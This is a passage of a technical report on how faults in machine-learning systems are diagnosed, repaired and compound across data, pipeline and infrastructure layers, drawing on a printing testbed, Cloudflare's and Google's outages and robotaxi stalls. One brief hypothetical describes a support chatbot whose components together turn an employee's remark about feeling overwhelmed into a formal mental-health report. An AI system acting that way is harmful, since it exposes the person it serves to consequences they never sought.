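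The separate heads helped. They clearly beat the shared head on class imbalance and singularity, and they beat the tree methods on sensors and distribution shift. On the two easiest hazards, however, the much simpler random forest did just as well. All the simulated circuits derive from the same 95 recordings, so the test tasks resembled the training tasks more than tasks from a new printer would.

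Even if the model scored highly, an engineer would still have to find out which sensor had failed, because the model detects only that some sensor has. The engineer would also have to judge how severe the hazard is, which Zeng and colleagues left to future work. The model can identify only the hazards it has learned, so it would either miss wrong labels, training-serving skew or a processor that miscalculates, or mistake them for another hazard.

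### The follow-up regression

Knowing which hazard is present doesn't tell a plant how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues approached that question with data from the same testbed. They used regression, which fits a formula of the form

y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + ε

where y is a task's F1 score or its inference time, each x records the presence of a condition such as a failed sensor, and ε is the part the formula leaves unexplained. Each coefficient β estimates how much that condition changes y when everything else stays the same.

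Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so a few extreme results can pull the coefficients far from where the other data would put them. Hazards produce many extreme results. The researchers' method, DPD-Lasso, therefore gives each observation a weight proportional to

exp(−α r² / 2σ²)

where r is the gap between the observed and the predicted value, σ is the typical size of that gap, and α sets how strictly the method treats outliers. With α = 1, an observation one σ away from its prediction keeps 61% of the weight of a perfectly predicted one, and an observation three σ away keeps about 1%. The method calculates the weights, refits the formula, and repeats both steps until the coefficients settle. The "Lasso" part adds a penalty that sets unimportant coefficients to zero.

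The data set has 14,901 observations and 20 predictors. Wang and colleagues do not explain the number of observations, but it is three times 4,967, so it could represent one observation for each of three models in 4,967 completed tasks. They repeatedly fitted the formula to a random 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. DPD-Lasso predicted both the F1 score and the inference time with smaller errors than either a standard Lasso or an established outlier-resistant method.

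The advantage over the standard Lasso is surprising. Ordinary least squares picks the linear formula with the smallest squared error. With more than 10,000 training observations for 20 predictors, a lightly penalised version should be hard to beat on test data with the same mix of outliers.

Wang and colleagues describe their method as quantifying the impact of hazards, but they print only the prediction errors and give no coefficient for any hazard. A plant manager therefore cannot learn from the paper whether a failed sensor harms performance more than a distribution shift. Even with the coefficients, the method might give little weight to the failures that matter most, because it down-weights outliers, and a task whose F1 score collapses under several hazards may well count as one.

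The analysis also leaves out the cyber-physical layer. Any non-zero level of node or communication failure stopped the system completely, so the researchers removed those two factors and their data.

The 20 predictors also leave little room for interactions, which would show whether two hazards together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Giving each hazard, printer and model one column for every level above its baseline already takes 23 columns. If a failed sensor lowers the F1 score by 0.10 and noise lowers it by 0.15, a formula without interactions predicts a loss of 0.25 from both, whatever the actual loss is.

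### Which repair fits which cause

Zeng and colleagues chose one kind of repair for each layer. For a data hazard, the system replaces the corrupted inputs with data from a similar printer, and the plant then deals with the source, for example by recalibrating a sensor. For a pipeline hazard, the system uses the pipelines of a similar printer. For an infrastructure hazard, the cloud reassigns the task to another node.

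A spare computer fixes a crash because only a working machine was missing, but it does not fix a data error, since it performs the same calculation on the same input. If the sheath gas sensor is stuck at 50, every node receives the same wrong reading and returns the same wrong class. An operator who sees ten spare nodes return the same result might conclude that it is sound.

| Fault | Move the task to another node | Replace the model | Replace or correct the data |
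|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed fog node | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Processor that miscalculates | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Singular model | Repeats the error if the new node runs the same model | Works | No effect |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats the error | Helps only if the new model can do without that sensor | Works |
| New product setting | Repeats the error | Works if the new model has learned the new range | Harmful, because the readings are right |

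An engineer can also use a repair as a test. If a second node gives a different answer for the same input and the same model version, the fault is in one of the nodes or its software. If the nodes agree, the engineer can run the model on a stored batch of circuits with known resistance. Good results on the stored batch and bad ones on the new batch suggest that the data have changed.

Some emergency measures work without a diagnosis. Switching to manual inspection protects the plant's customers whatever the cause, and going back to the previous release undoes any fault that came with the latest one. Microsoft's engineers seem to work this way, since code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. But a quick fix can hide a fault that returns later, as happened when Anthropic's engineers removed their workaround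 for disappearing words.

Zeng and colleagues' data repair has a more basic weakness. The system replaces printer 1's faulty readings with readings from printer 5, which describe the circuits printer 5 made. The F1 score recovers because the classifier is now judging those circuits instead, and the plant still doesn't know which of printer 1's circuits are bad. The substitution makes more sense as a source of training data than as a way to judge printer 1's circuits.

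The choice of the most similar printer is also easier in the simulation than in a factory. The system compares the last layers of two printers' networks by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two lists of parameters point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers created the five printers by altering the last layer of one network, so the comparison examines exactly the part in which the printers differ. Real printers may differ in nozzle wear or in the calibration of their sensors, and the last layer might not reflect that.

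### How to measure recovery

Zeng and colleagues measure a repair using the times when performance falls below the satisfactory level P_S (t₁), when the repair begins (t₂) and when performance returns to P_S (t₃). They define four measures from these times and report one example for a data hazard and one for a pipeline hazard.

| Measure | Definition | Data hazard | Pipeline hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
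| Failure duration | t₃ − t₁ | 665 seconds | 711 seconds |
| Performance retention | Mean performance from t₁ to t₃ | 0.598 | 0.759 |
| Restoration rate | Performance after recovery, divided by performance before the failure | 0.822 | 0.897 |
| Recovery efficiency | (t₃ − t₂) / (t₃ − t₁) | Not computed | Not computed |

The durations mainly reflect the length of a task. The F1 score is available only when a task ends, after 360 seconds on average, and any improvement appears only when the next task finishes. Both failures lasted just under two average tasks, so a faster diagnosis would hardly have shortened them.

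Repairing the data hazard returned the F1 score to the satisfactory level of 0.75, but the restoration rate was 0.822, meaning the score was still about 18% lower than before the failure.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data hazard was more severe than the pipeline hazard. But they measured performance by the best of the three pipelines and never made more than two of them singular, so at least one healthy pipeline was always left to determine the score. The mean performance of 0.759 during the failure is also puzzling, because performance during a failure is by definition below the threshold P_S, which they set at 0.75 in the data example. Either the pipeline example had a different threshold or the period included some satisfactory performance.

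These are single examples, and the researchers did not demonstrate moving a task to another node or try a mismatched repair, such as a new model for a stuck sensor. The case for matching the repair to the cause therefore rests on reasoning about repeated calculations rather than on their measurements.

Zeng and colleagues treat a higher recovery efficiency as better, but the measure is the share of the failure's duration spent on repair, so a slower repair raises it.

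| Repair begins after | Performance recovers after | Recovery efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.5 |
| 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.9 |
| 90 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.1 |

A plant that recovers in 20 seconds scores worse than one that detects the fault just as quickly but takes nine times as long to repair it. As the last row shows, the measure penalises late detection, but only relative to the repair time. The researchers could not calculate it for the printing experiment because t₁ and t₂ were the same. Putting the times into the formula anyway would have given a perfect 1, however long the repair took.

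Reporting the time to detection and the time to repair separately avoids the problem. *Compound AI System Reliability* does this with a test system of six parts, including a document retriever, a language model and a set of tools. The experiment runs each of 23 faults, such as a silent change to the component that turns text into numbers for searching, 100 times with and without each candidate protection. It records the detection time, the repair time and the share of simultaneous requests the fault affects.

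### Diagnosis in working systems

A real operations team has less evidence than the printing testbed provides. No one tells the team about the hazard, the labels may arrive weeks later, and the possible causes can't all be listed in advance. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven groups. The incident records of language-model services, by contrast, contain almost no data faults. The difference is probably because most of the focus-group teams run models on tables that other teams keep changing.

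Teams in six sessions monitored the model's predictions more closely than any other signal. Almost any fault eventually changes the predictions, so monitoring them helps detect faults but does little to identify the cause. Symptoms can also suggest the wrong layer. One team had an alert on throughput to catch failing servers, but when throughput fell sharply, the engineers found that an upstream feature was arriving empty.

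A symptom can be more typical of one fault and still be more likely to come from another, if the other is more common. Suppose that throughput drops after 90% of server faults but only 20% of missing-feature faults, and that missing features are five times as common. Out of 60 faults, 10 would be server faults, causing 9 drops, and 50 would be missing features, causing 10 drops. A drop is therefore slightly more likely to come from a missing feature. Diagnosis has to account for how often each fault occurs, and a model trained on 1,458 equally common combinations has learned frequencies that don't match those in any real plant.

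Finding the cause of a failure can take a long time. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the way source data entered the system, several steps earlier. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Teams in two sessions had software-generated diagrams of how each table feeds the next, and one team used its diagram to quickly find the filter that had shrunk a sample. Teams in five sessions had no such overview and relied on memory and manual checks.

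The records that would help find the cause often exist. Teams store the versions of their code and settings, but their tools do not connect a new version with the alert that follows it, so an engineer has to think of looking for the link. These are practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers did not examine the teams' alerts or incident logs.

Before looking for a cause, a team has to decide whether anything is wrong, because metrics "naturally go up or down", as one participant put it. Several teams therefore compare groups of customers. A national holiday should change sales in one country, while a broken data source is likely to affect every country. One team found that predictions had shifted for every group, though in different ways, and traced the cause to an outage in an upstream system. The same team reduced false alarms by combining signals, for example by reacting only when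 a feature had more missing values and the predictions shifted at the same time.

The right repair depends heavily on the cause. If the printer's sheath gas reading moves from 50 to 54 because of a new product, the plant should update the model. If it moves because the sensor has drifted, the plant should recalibrate the sensor, since updating the model would fit it to the error. The plant cannot tell which has happened from the readings alone, but it could check with an independent flow meter. One of the focus groups described a similar problem, in which a team's model retrained on data from a temporary disturbance, adapted to it, and then did worse when the disturbance ended.

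*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity: a change in the population and a fault in the code that computes features can alter the same inputs. Engineers can find the faulty step through lineage, the record of the sources and steps that produced each feature, but lineage doesn't show how much the fault harms the model. The paper proposes testing both changes together to measure the fault's effect on the model while the population is also changing.

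Automatic diagnosis has trouble with the last step, choosing among the candidate components. In the software incidents studied in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), the component at fault was among the candidates in 99% of cases but had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. A fault often does its most visible damage in another component. The paper proposes giving a small language model a profile of how each component behaves when nothing is wrong, so that routine anomalies count for less.

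The wider literature shows the same imbalance between detection and diagnosis. A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues collected 94 sources on monitoring in production, 57 of them tool websites, preprints and other material outside academic journals and conferences. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the investigation by reading logs and comparing subgroups. Finding the root cause across several components was the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, and only a few sources offer direct help with it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by largely the same team, covered 136 studies and also found automated solutions scarce.

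One reason is that each tool monitors only part of a system. The 2026 review divides a system into data preparation, the model, agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), servers and the application. None of the 94 sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. A tool that monitors the model but not the servers cannot distinguish a model fault from a server fault. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report tests in live production.

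The automatic responses in the review mostly either block unacceptable output or retrain the model. Both follow fixed rules that do not depend on diagnosing the cause. Retraining makes sense when a new product appears, but after a sensor sticks, it produces a model that has learned from the stuck value.

Naveed and colleagues recommend a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause, and its severity, to a repair. This would apply the idea behind the printing experiment on a larger scale. They also want researchers to inject faults into several layers at once and to report how often a tool ranks the true cause first and how long engineers take to go from alert to repair. They propose that new tools first recommend repairs, then carry them out with a person's approval, and act alone only after their choices have proved correct.

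## How do faults cross from one layer to another and compound?

If the printer's sheath gas sensor sticks and the plant retrains its model on the stuck readings, replacing the sensor will not fix the model, because the fault has moved from the data layer into the AI pipeline layer. Faults spread or combine in at least four ways.

| Pattern | What happens | Example from the printing plant |
|---|---|---|
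| Chain | One fault causes the next | A full disk stops the database from saving readings, so the pipeline reuses old ones and misjudges new circuits |
| Common cause | One fault disables several parts at once | A power cut stops a fog node and the sensors it reads |
| Feedback loop | The system's outputs become its later training data | Circuits that the classifier passes enter the training set as good |
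| Masking | One fault hides another | A sensor that reads too high cancels an error in the code |

Incidents often show more than one pattern. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was a chain of faults, and one bad file also reached every machine in the company's network.

### A permission change that crashed web servers

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a person or a program sent each request. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses as inputs. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new copy to all its machines so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

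In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to 11:05 (all times are UTC), when engineers changed the permissions in that database to make it more secure and reliable. The change also let users see descriptions of a second set of tables, which had been hidden until then. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns by the table's name but did not specify which database to look in. It had returned the right columns while only one database was visible, but after the change it returned the columns from both, which filled the feature file with duplicate rows.

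The software on Cloudflare's machines reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the error, and the program crashed. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page. According to the post-mortem, the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number of rows must have more than tripled if the figure of 60 is right.

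| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | First errors (the post-mortem gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two affected services around the failure |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file goes out and most traffic recovers |
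| 17:06 | All services work normally |

An automatic test found the failure within minutes, but engineers needed about two more hours to find the cause, partly because they first suspected an attack. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database cluster. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the cluster that already had the change. The whole network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare had also recently seen a run of very large attacks. Then its status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

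The engineers also began by investigating Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software. Cloudflare's login service for its customers' applications depended on both Workers KV and the crashed software, so most users could not log in until the bypass at 13:05.

The same bad file made machines that still ran an older version of the software give every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Customers whose rules block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, with no error to explain why.

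It is hard to name a single root cause. The earliest fault was the missing database name in the query, which had no effect until the permissions changed, but a higher limit or proper handling of the error would also have kept the servers up. Cloudflare plans to address the later faults, including by checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users and by adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

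The failure crossed layers twice, from a shared database to a model's input list and from there to the servers, while the model itself was sound. Software without machine learning can fail the same way. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, in which a policy change put blank fields into a table that Google copies worldwide within seconds. The program that read the table lacked suitable error handling, so it crashed repeatedly in every region.

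### Retry storms

Repairing the first fault may not end the failure. After the good file went out at 14:30, people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard tried again. Their attempts, along with automatic retries, overloaded the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, until engineers added capacity. Earlier in the outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools had used so much processing power to record details of each crash that they slowed the traffic that still worked.

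Retrying is sensible when a failure is brief. When the cause is overload, each retry adds to the load, and retries multiply if several programs call one another. Suppose a website calls a prediction service, which calls a feature store, which calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to 3 times. One visitor's click can then produce

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

requests to a database that is already struggling. This is called a retry storm.

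The usual defence is exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its waiting time after each failure. A program that retries every second makes about 3,600 attempts in an hour, while one that waits 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on makes 12.

*Compound AI System Reliability*, a study of 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components, describes a loop of this kind. A tool returned a malformed reply, and the coordinating program kept repeating the request. The program had no backoff, and this error was not on its list of errors not to retry. The loop ran over a weekend and cost $2,400 in fees. Backoff alone would have made it much cheaper, but only a limit on the number of attempts would have stopped it.

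*Compound AI System Reliability* also covers ten incidents in which a tool responded too slowly. The coordinating program kept the request's memory in use and blocked other requests while it waited. In eight of the ten, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

### Cascades that leave every component working

The researchers recorded where each of the 150 incidents began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. In 34% of them, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through later ones ("cascade amplification"). In 51%, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong ("silent degradation"). Silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes for crashes.

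Only 11% of the incidents showed two or more of the study's three recurring patterns, the third of which is output in a valid format with the wrong meaning (22%). At most 11% were therefore both silent and cascading, so the 4.2 days does not measure how long a cascade takes to detect.

One company had a system that answered questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a language model. Such a system searches by meaning, using an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the question's list with each document's by cosine similarity. The system failed after a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model while the part that processed the questions kept the old one.

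Two embedding models do not arrange texts in the same way, so comparing a list of numbers from one with a list from the other means little. The comparison still produced similarity scores, but their average fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search component always returns a fixed number of documents, however poor the matches are, so it kept returning them. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

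No component had failed, and either embedding model would have worked if the company had used it for both the documents and the queries. A check between the components could have caught the fault. In their laboratory tests, the researchers required an average similarity of at least 0.62 before the language model could use the documents. That limit would have stopped a system whose average was 0.41, though each system needs its own limit.

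The 34% and 51% are shares of only those incidents that had a documented root cause and had affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. The researchers also excluded ordinary cloud outages, which probably raises the share of cascades. They took 97 incidents from public records, mostly of projects that use two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 are anonymised reports from a small number of organisations, and outsiders cannot check them.

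The researchers tested the protections on only one laboratory system. One was a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds and returns a standard fallback answer instead. It reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. A circuit breaker that counts only error codes would have missed the embedding fault, because every request succeeded, so the researchers recommend that it also track output quality. Systems with three or more of the protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. The gain may be smaller in practice because many companies already use retries with backoff, which the comparison did not include.

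### One power cut and 829 cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Many traffic lights went dark. The power cut was a common cause because it put every traffic light in an area out of action at once, so every Waymo car there faced the same difficulty.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and sometimes asks a person at Waymo to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests arrived in a spike. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had set up the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

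Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that it had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, although some signals were out by noon. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car needed outside help to proceed. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, not cars, and some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

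Waymo has declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 200 cars are driving in the dark area and each reaches a dark signal every 10 minutes, which makes 20 crossings a minute. The remote staff can answer 8 requests a minute. If one crossing in four leads to a request, 5 requests arrive each minute and the staff keep up. If one crossing in two does, 10 arrive each minute and a queue forms. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still driving make only 8 a minute. With N cars waiting, that happens when

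(200 − N) / 20 = 8

which gives N = 40. Forty cars are then standing at intersections, each for about 5 minutes. Doubling the share of uncertain crossings has turned a short wait into a traffic problem. Standing cars also make the streets more crowded and harder to read, which could lead the other cars to ask more often.

The same backlog affected the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, most of it on hold. At a hearing in March, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests for remote help. A disabled Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m. when firefighters reached the substation where the outage had begun, and they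 had to move it to make room for more crews.

That incident and the hotline calls from about 3 p.m. came before the time Waymo gives for the start of its trouble. The city's records can't settle when the trouble began because staff don't keep them to evaluate driverless cars. The city found 42 reported incidents involving such cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many. It also says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

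Waymo had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its own buildings had lost power too. The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that each car did roughly what its designers intended. But Waymo's fixes include software. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there ask less often.

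### Wuhan, March 2026

A similar failure happened in China three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stalled on roads in Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide.

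A lost connection probably stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were, and that several other vehicles drove into the back of them. One passenger said customer service had told him about a network fault. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published a cause when the cars returned to some outer districts of the city in August, so this explanation rests on press reports.

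When one driverless car has a problem, stopping is reasonable because other traffic can usually go round it. Stopping is dangerous when a hundred cars do it together on main roads, and a test of a single car would not reveal this. A mandatory Chinese standard, whose final draft was ready in June 2026, would require a driverless car to cope on its own with a poor connection or a failure of remote help.

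### Feedback loops

A feedback loop can make a model worse even if no new fault occurs. Suppose the printing plant at first measures the resistance of every circuit, and its first classifier finds 80% of the bad ones. To save money, the plant then measures only the circuits that the classifier flags, records the rest as good, and trains each new model on these records. Suppose also that each new model finds 80% of the circuits recorded as bad and none of the bad ones recorded as good. Each model then finds a smaller share of all the bad circuits than the one before.

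| Model | Bad circuits it really finds | Score on the plant's own records |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 64% | 80% |
| Third | 51% | 80% |
| Fourth | 41% | 80% |

The records show steady performance because every faulty circuit the classifier misses is recorded as good. A real decline would probably be slower, since a new model would catch some circuits that resemble those its predecessor flagged. The plant can break the loop by measuring a small random sample of the circuits that the classifier passed, which would give it some labels that do not depend on the model's output.

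The wildlife project in Sambasivan and colleagues' study of data cascades could develop the same feedback loop. If rangers recorded poaching only where the model sent them, the next model would learn that poaching happens there. Such loops are hard to document afterward because the records lack the cases that would reveal them.

### Masking

In the earlier example of training-serving skew, the serving code included the first 5 seconds of each print, when the gas was still building up, so a steady flow of 50 units reached the network as 44. Now suppose that the sensor has also drifted and reads 6 units too high. The serving code then computes

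(5 × 32 + 15 × 56) / 20 = 50

and the network receives the right number. A technician who notices the drift and recalibrates the sensor brings back the value of 44, and the system begins to reject every ordinary circuit. The plant would naturally blame the recalibration and might undo it.

The workaround that Anthropic's engineers removed in August 2025 had masked a fault, and the display change in spring 2026 hid a Claude Code bug. An outage can also mask faults that would otherwise cause wrong predictions.

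### "Changing anything changes everything"

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described one reason for such surprises, which they called entanglement. A model mixes all its inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses the rest. They summed this up as "changing anything changes everything", and applied it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

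Suppose the plant has two equally noisy sensors for the sheath gas flow, and the model estimates the flow from both. The best unbiased estimate weights each sensor in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its noise, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the first sensor wears and its σ doubles, its 1/σ² falls to a quarter of its old value, and retraining changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The model now relies much more on the second sensor, although that sensor hasn't changed. If the second sensor later drifts by 2 units, the estimate will be wrong by 1.6 units, instead of 1.0 with the old weights.

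### When two faults do more damage than their sum

The drift did more damage because of the worn sensor. Two faults interact when their joint damage differs from the sum of the damage that each does alone. If D stands for damage, the interaction between faults A and B is

I = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Faults compound when I is positive. The table shows invented figures for the extra wrong classes in every 1,000 circuits.

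| Two faults | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sheath gas sensor and the vibration sensor both stick | 10 | 15 | 80 | +55 |
| Noise affects printer 1, and printer 2 has the wrong settings file | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| The sensor reads 6 units high, and the code reads 6 units low | 60 | 900 | 0 | −960 |

In the first row, a clogged nozzle disturbs both the gas flow and the vibration, so the network needs only one of the two readings to detect it. The faults in the second row are unrelated and affect different printers. The last row is the masking example.

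The size of an interaction depends on how one measures damage. If two unrelated faults each halve the share of requests that succeed, together they reduce it from 100% to 25%, a loss of 75 percentage points. Each fault alone would reduce it by 50 points, so subtracting the separate losses from the combined loss gives an interaction of −25 points, even though neither fault affects the other. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore needs to say how they measured damage.

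An AI system can also fail when none of its parts is broken. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that the parts of a system can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file, although each step is defensible. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how the parts interact as well as each part separately. This is often difficult because different companies control the parts. They support their argument with reasoning and examples, not measurements.

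To measure how two faults interact, researchers have to observe the system with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both. A post-mortem usually describes only the last case. Cloudflare's is slightly better because it describes what the same bad file did in two versions of its software, one that crashed and one that did not. The account of the Waymo incident does not show how the cars would have handled the dark traffic signals if there had been enough remote staff.

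The 150-incident study adds few measurements of this kind. Its researchers report that retrieval failures multiplied errors in the later text-generation step by 2.3, but do not explain how they calculated this. Their laboratory tests introduced one fault at a time, so the tests could not reveal interactions between faults. Testing every pair of their 23 faults would take 253 combinations. Zeng and colleagues ran their hazards in combination on the printing testbed but have published no interaction effects.

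The ResiliNet experiments on neural networks split across machines give the clearest measurement of faults compounding. In networks with extra links and special training, losing the edge node cut accuracy by 4.5 points, losing the first fog node cut it by 2.2, and losing both cut it by 89.7, about 83 points more than the two separate drops combined. But both faults were simulated crashes in the cyber-physical layer, so this result doesn't show how faults compound across layers.

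## Do three layers capture how causes differ?

A fault can start in one layer and end up in another. The layers can still help an operator because faults that start in the same layer mostly behave alike, though the exceptions include some of the most damaging failures.

### How the causes compare

| | Data layer | AI pipeline layer | Cyber-physical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault starts | Sensors, labels, source tables, or a change in the process itself | Training, code, settings or a release | Processors, memory, power supplies or networks |
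| Is it visible? | Seldom, because wrong values often look ordinary | Sometimes: a crash is obvious, training-serving skew is not | Usually, because an answer is late or missing |
| Does it persist? | Until someone corrects the source, and longer if a model has learned from the bad data | Until someone corrects the software or restores an older version | Often only until a restart or a replacement |
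| Do copies of the system share it? | Yes, if they read the same input | Yes, if they run the same release | Usually not |
| Who can repair it? | Whoever runs the sensor, the process or the source | The developers of the model and its software | The operators of the computers and the network |

Infrastructure faults can go unnoticed. A chip with silent data corruption keeps returning results, and Anthropic's routing mistake lasted for weeks. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a similar fault in a gateway, which is software that passes an application's requests to several companies' language models. Two processes handled requests from the same conversation at the same moment. Each read the history, added its own turn and saved the result, so the later save erased the other process's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation, and every request returned a success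 code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because the model kept to its assigned persona less well when the gateway was busy. Data faults, in turn, can be obvious, as when Cloudflare's oversized feature file crashed its servers.

Replacing a broken part or restarting a system doesn't always end an infrastructure fault. If a GPU has corrupted the gradients during training, the damage stays in the model's parameters after the GPU is replaced, and a memory leak comes back after every restart.

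The layer in which a fault occurs is only a rough guide to whether copies of a system share it, which depends on what the copies have in common. A stuck sensor is a data fault, but if ten printers each have their own sensor, it affects only one of them. Nodes on one power supply fail together when the supply fails, even if each node is sound.

The last row holds only if the people who can repair the fault work for the company that suffers from it. But Unity took in bad data from a customer, and a company that rents a language model can't repair the model.

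### Four cases on the border

Zeng and colleagues call their seven hazards root causes, but they mostly file them by where the damage appears.

| Case | Where it begins | Where the damage appears | Layer in their scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | A physical device | The readings | Data |
| Class imbalance | A process that makes few bad circuits | The model's training and the precision of its alarms | Data |
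| Denial-of-service attack | A person outside the plant | The network | Cyber-physical |
| Compiler error | Software that translates the model for a chip | The model's answers | Not on their list |

Classifying a broken sensor as a data fault helps whoever has to find it, because comparing its readings with an independent measurement exposes the error whatever its origin. But one physical cause can then appear in two layers. If a cooling fault overheats both the fog node and the sensor beside it, the plant's records will show one data fault and one cyber-physical fault, and nobody may think to check the cooling. The printing experiment doesn't capture such shared causes either, because it varied sensor faults and node failures independently.

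Class imbalance can occur even when nothing is broken. In the experiment, 40% of the circuits are bad at the normal setting and only 10% at the most severe. A plant that reduced its defects from 40% to 10% would therefore have moved from normal operation to the worst hazard level, and a plant with 1% defects would be beyond the most severe setting. Removing the root cause would mean making more bad circuits, but the plant can instead change how it trains the model and which score it monitors. The cause is a mismatch between the model and its surroundings, neither of which is faulty by itself. Distribution shift is often the same kind of mismatch.

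The three layers leave out intent, which matters for a denial-of-service attack. Zeng and colleagues imitated the attack with many simultaneous downloads and uploads, which a badly timed backup would also produce. Moving the task to another node solves the backup problem, but an attacker can send traffic to the new node. Intent also complicates calculations about spare parts, because an attacker can choose to hit all five nodes at once. Researchers also disagree about which layer the attack belongs to. Yu and colleagues, in their 2024 survey of failure analysis and fault injection, put it in the topmost layer, the service that users deal with directly.

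The compiler error at Anthropic began in software, appeared only in some configurations, and made the model seem worse. Its origin makes it look like a pipeline fault, but an operator who saw which servers were affected might call it an infrastructure fault. The three layers have no obvious place for the libraries, drivers and compilers between a model and its chip. This omission is serious because incompatible software was the largest group of failures among people who ran open language models themselves.

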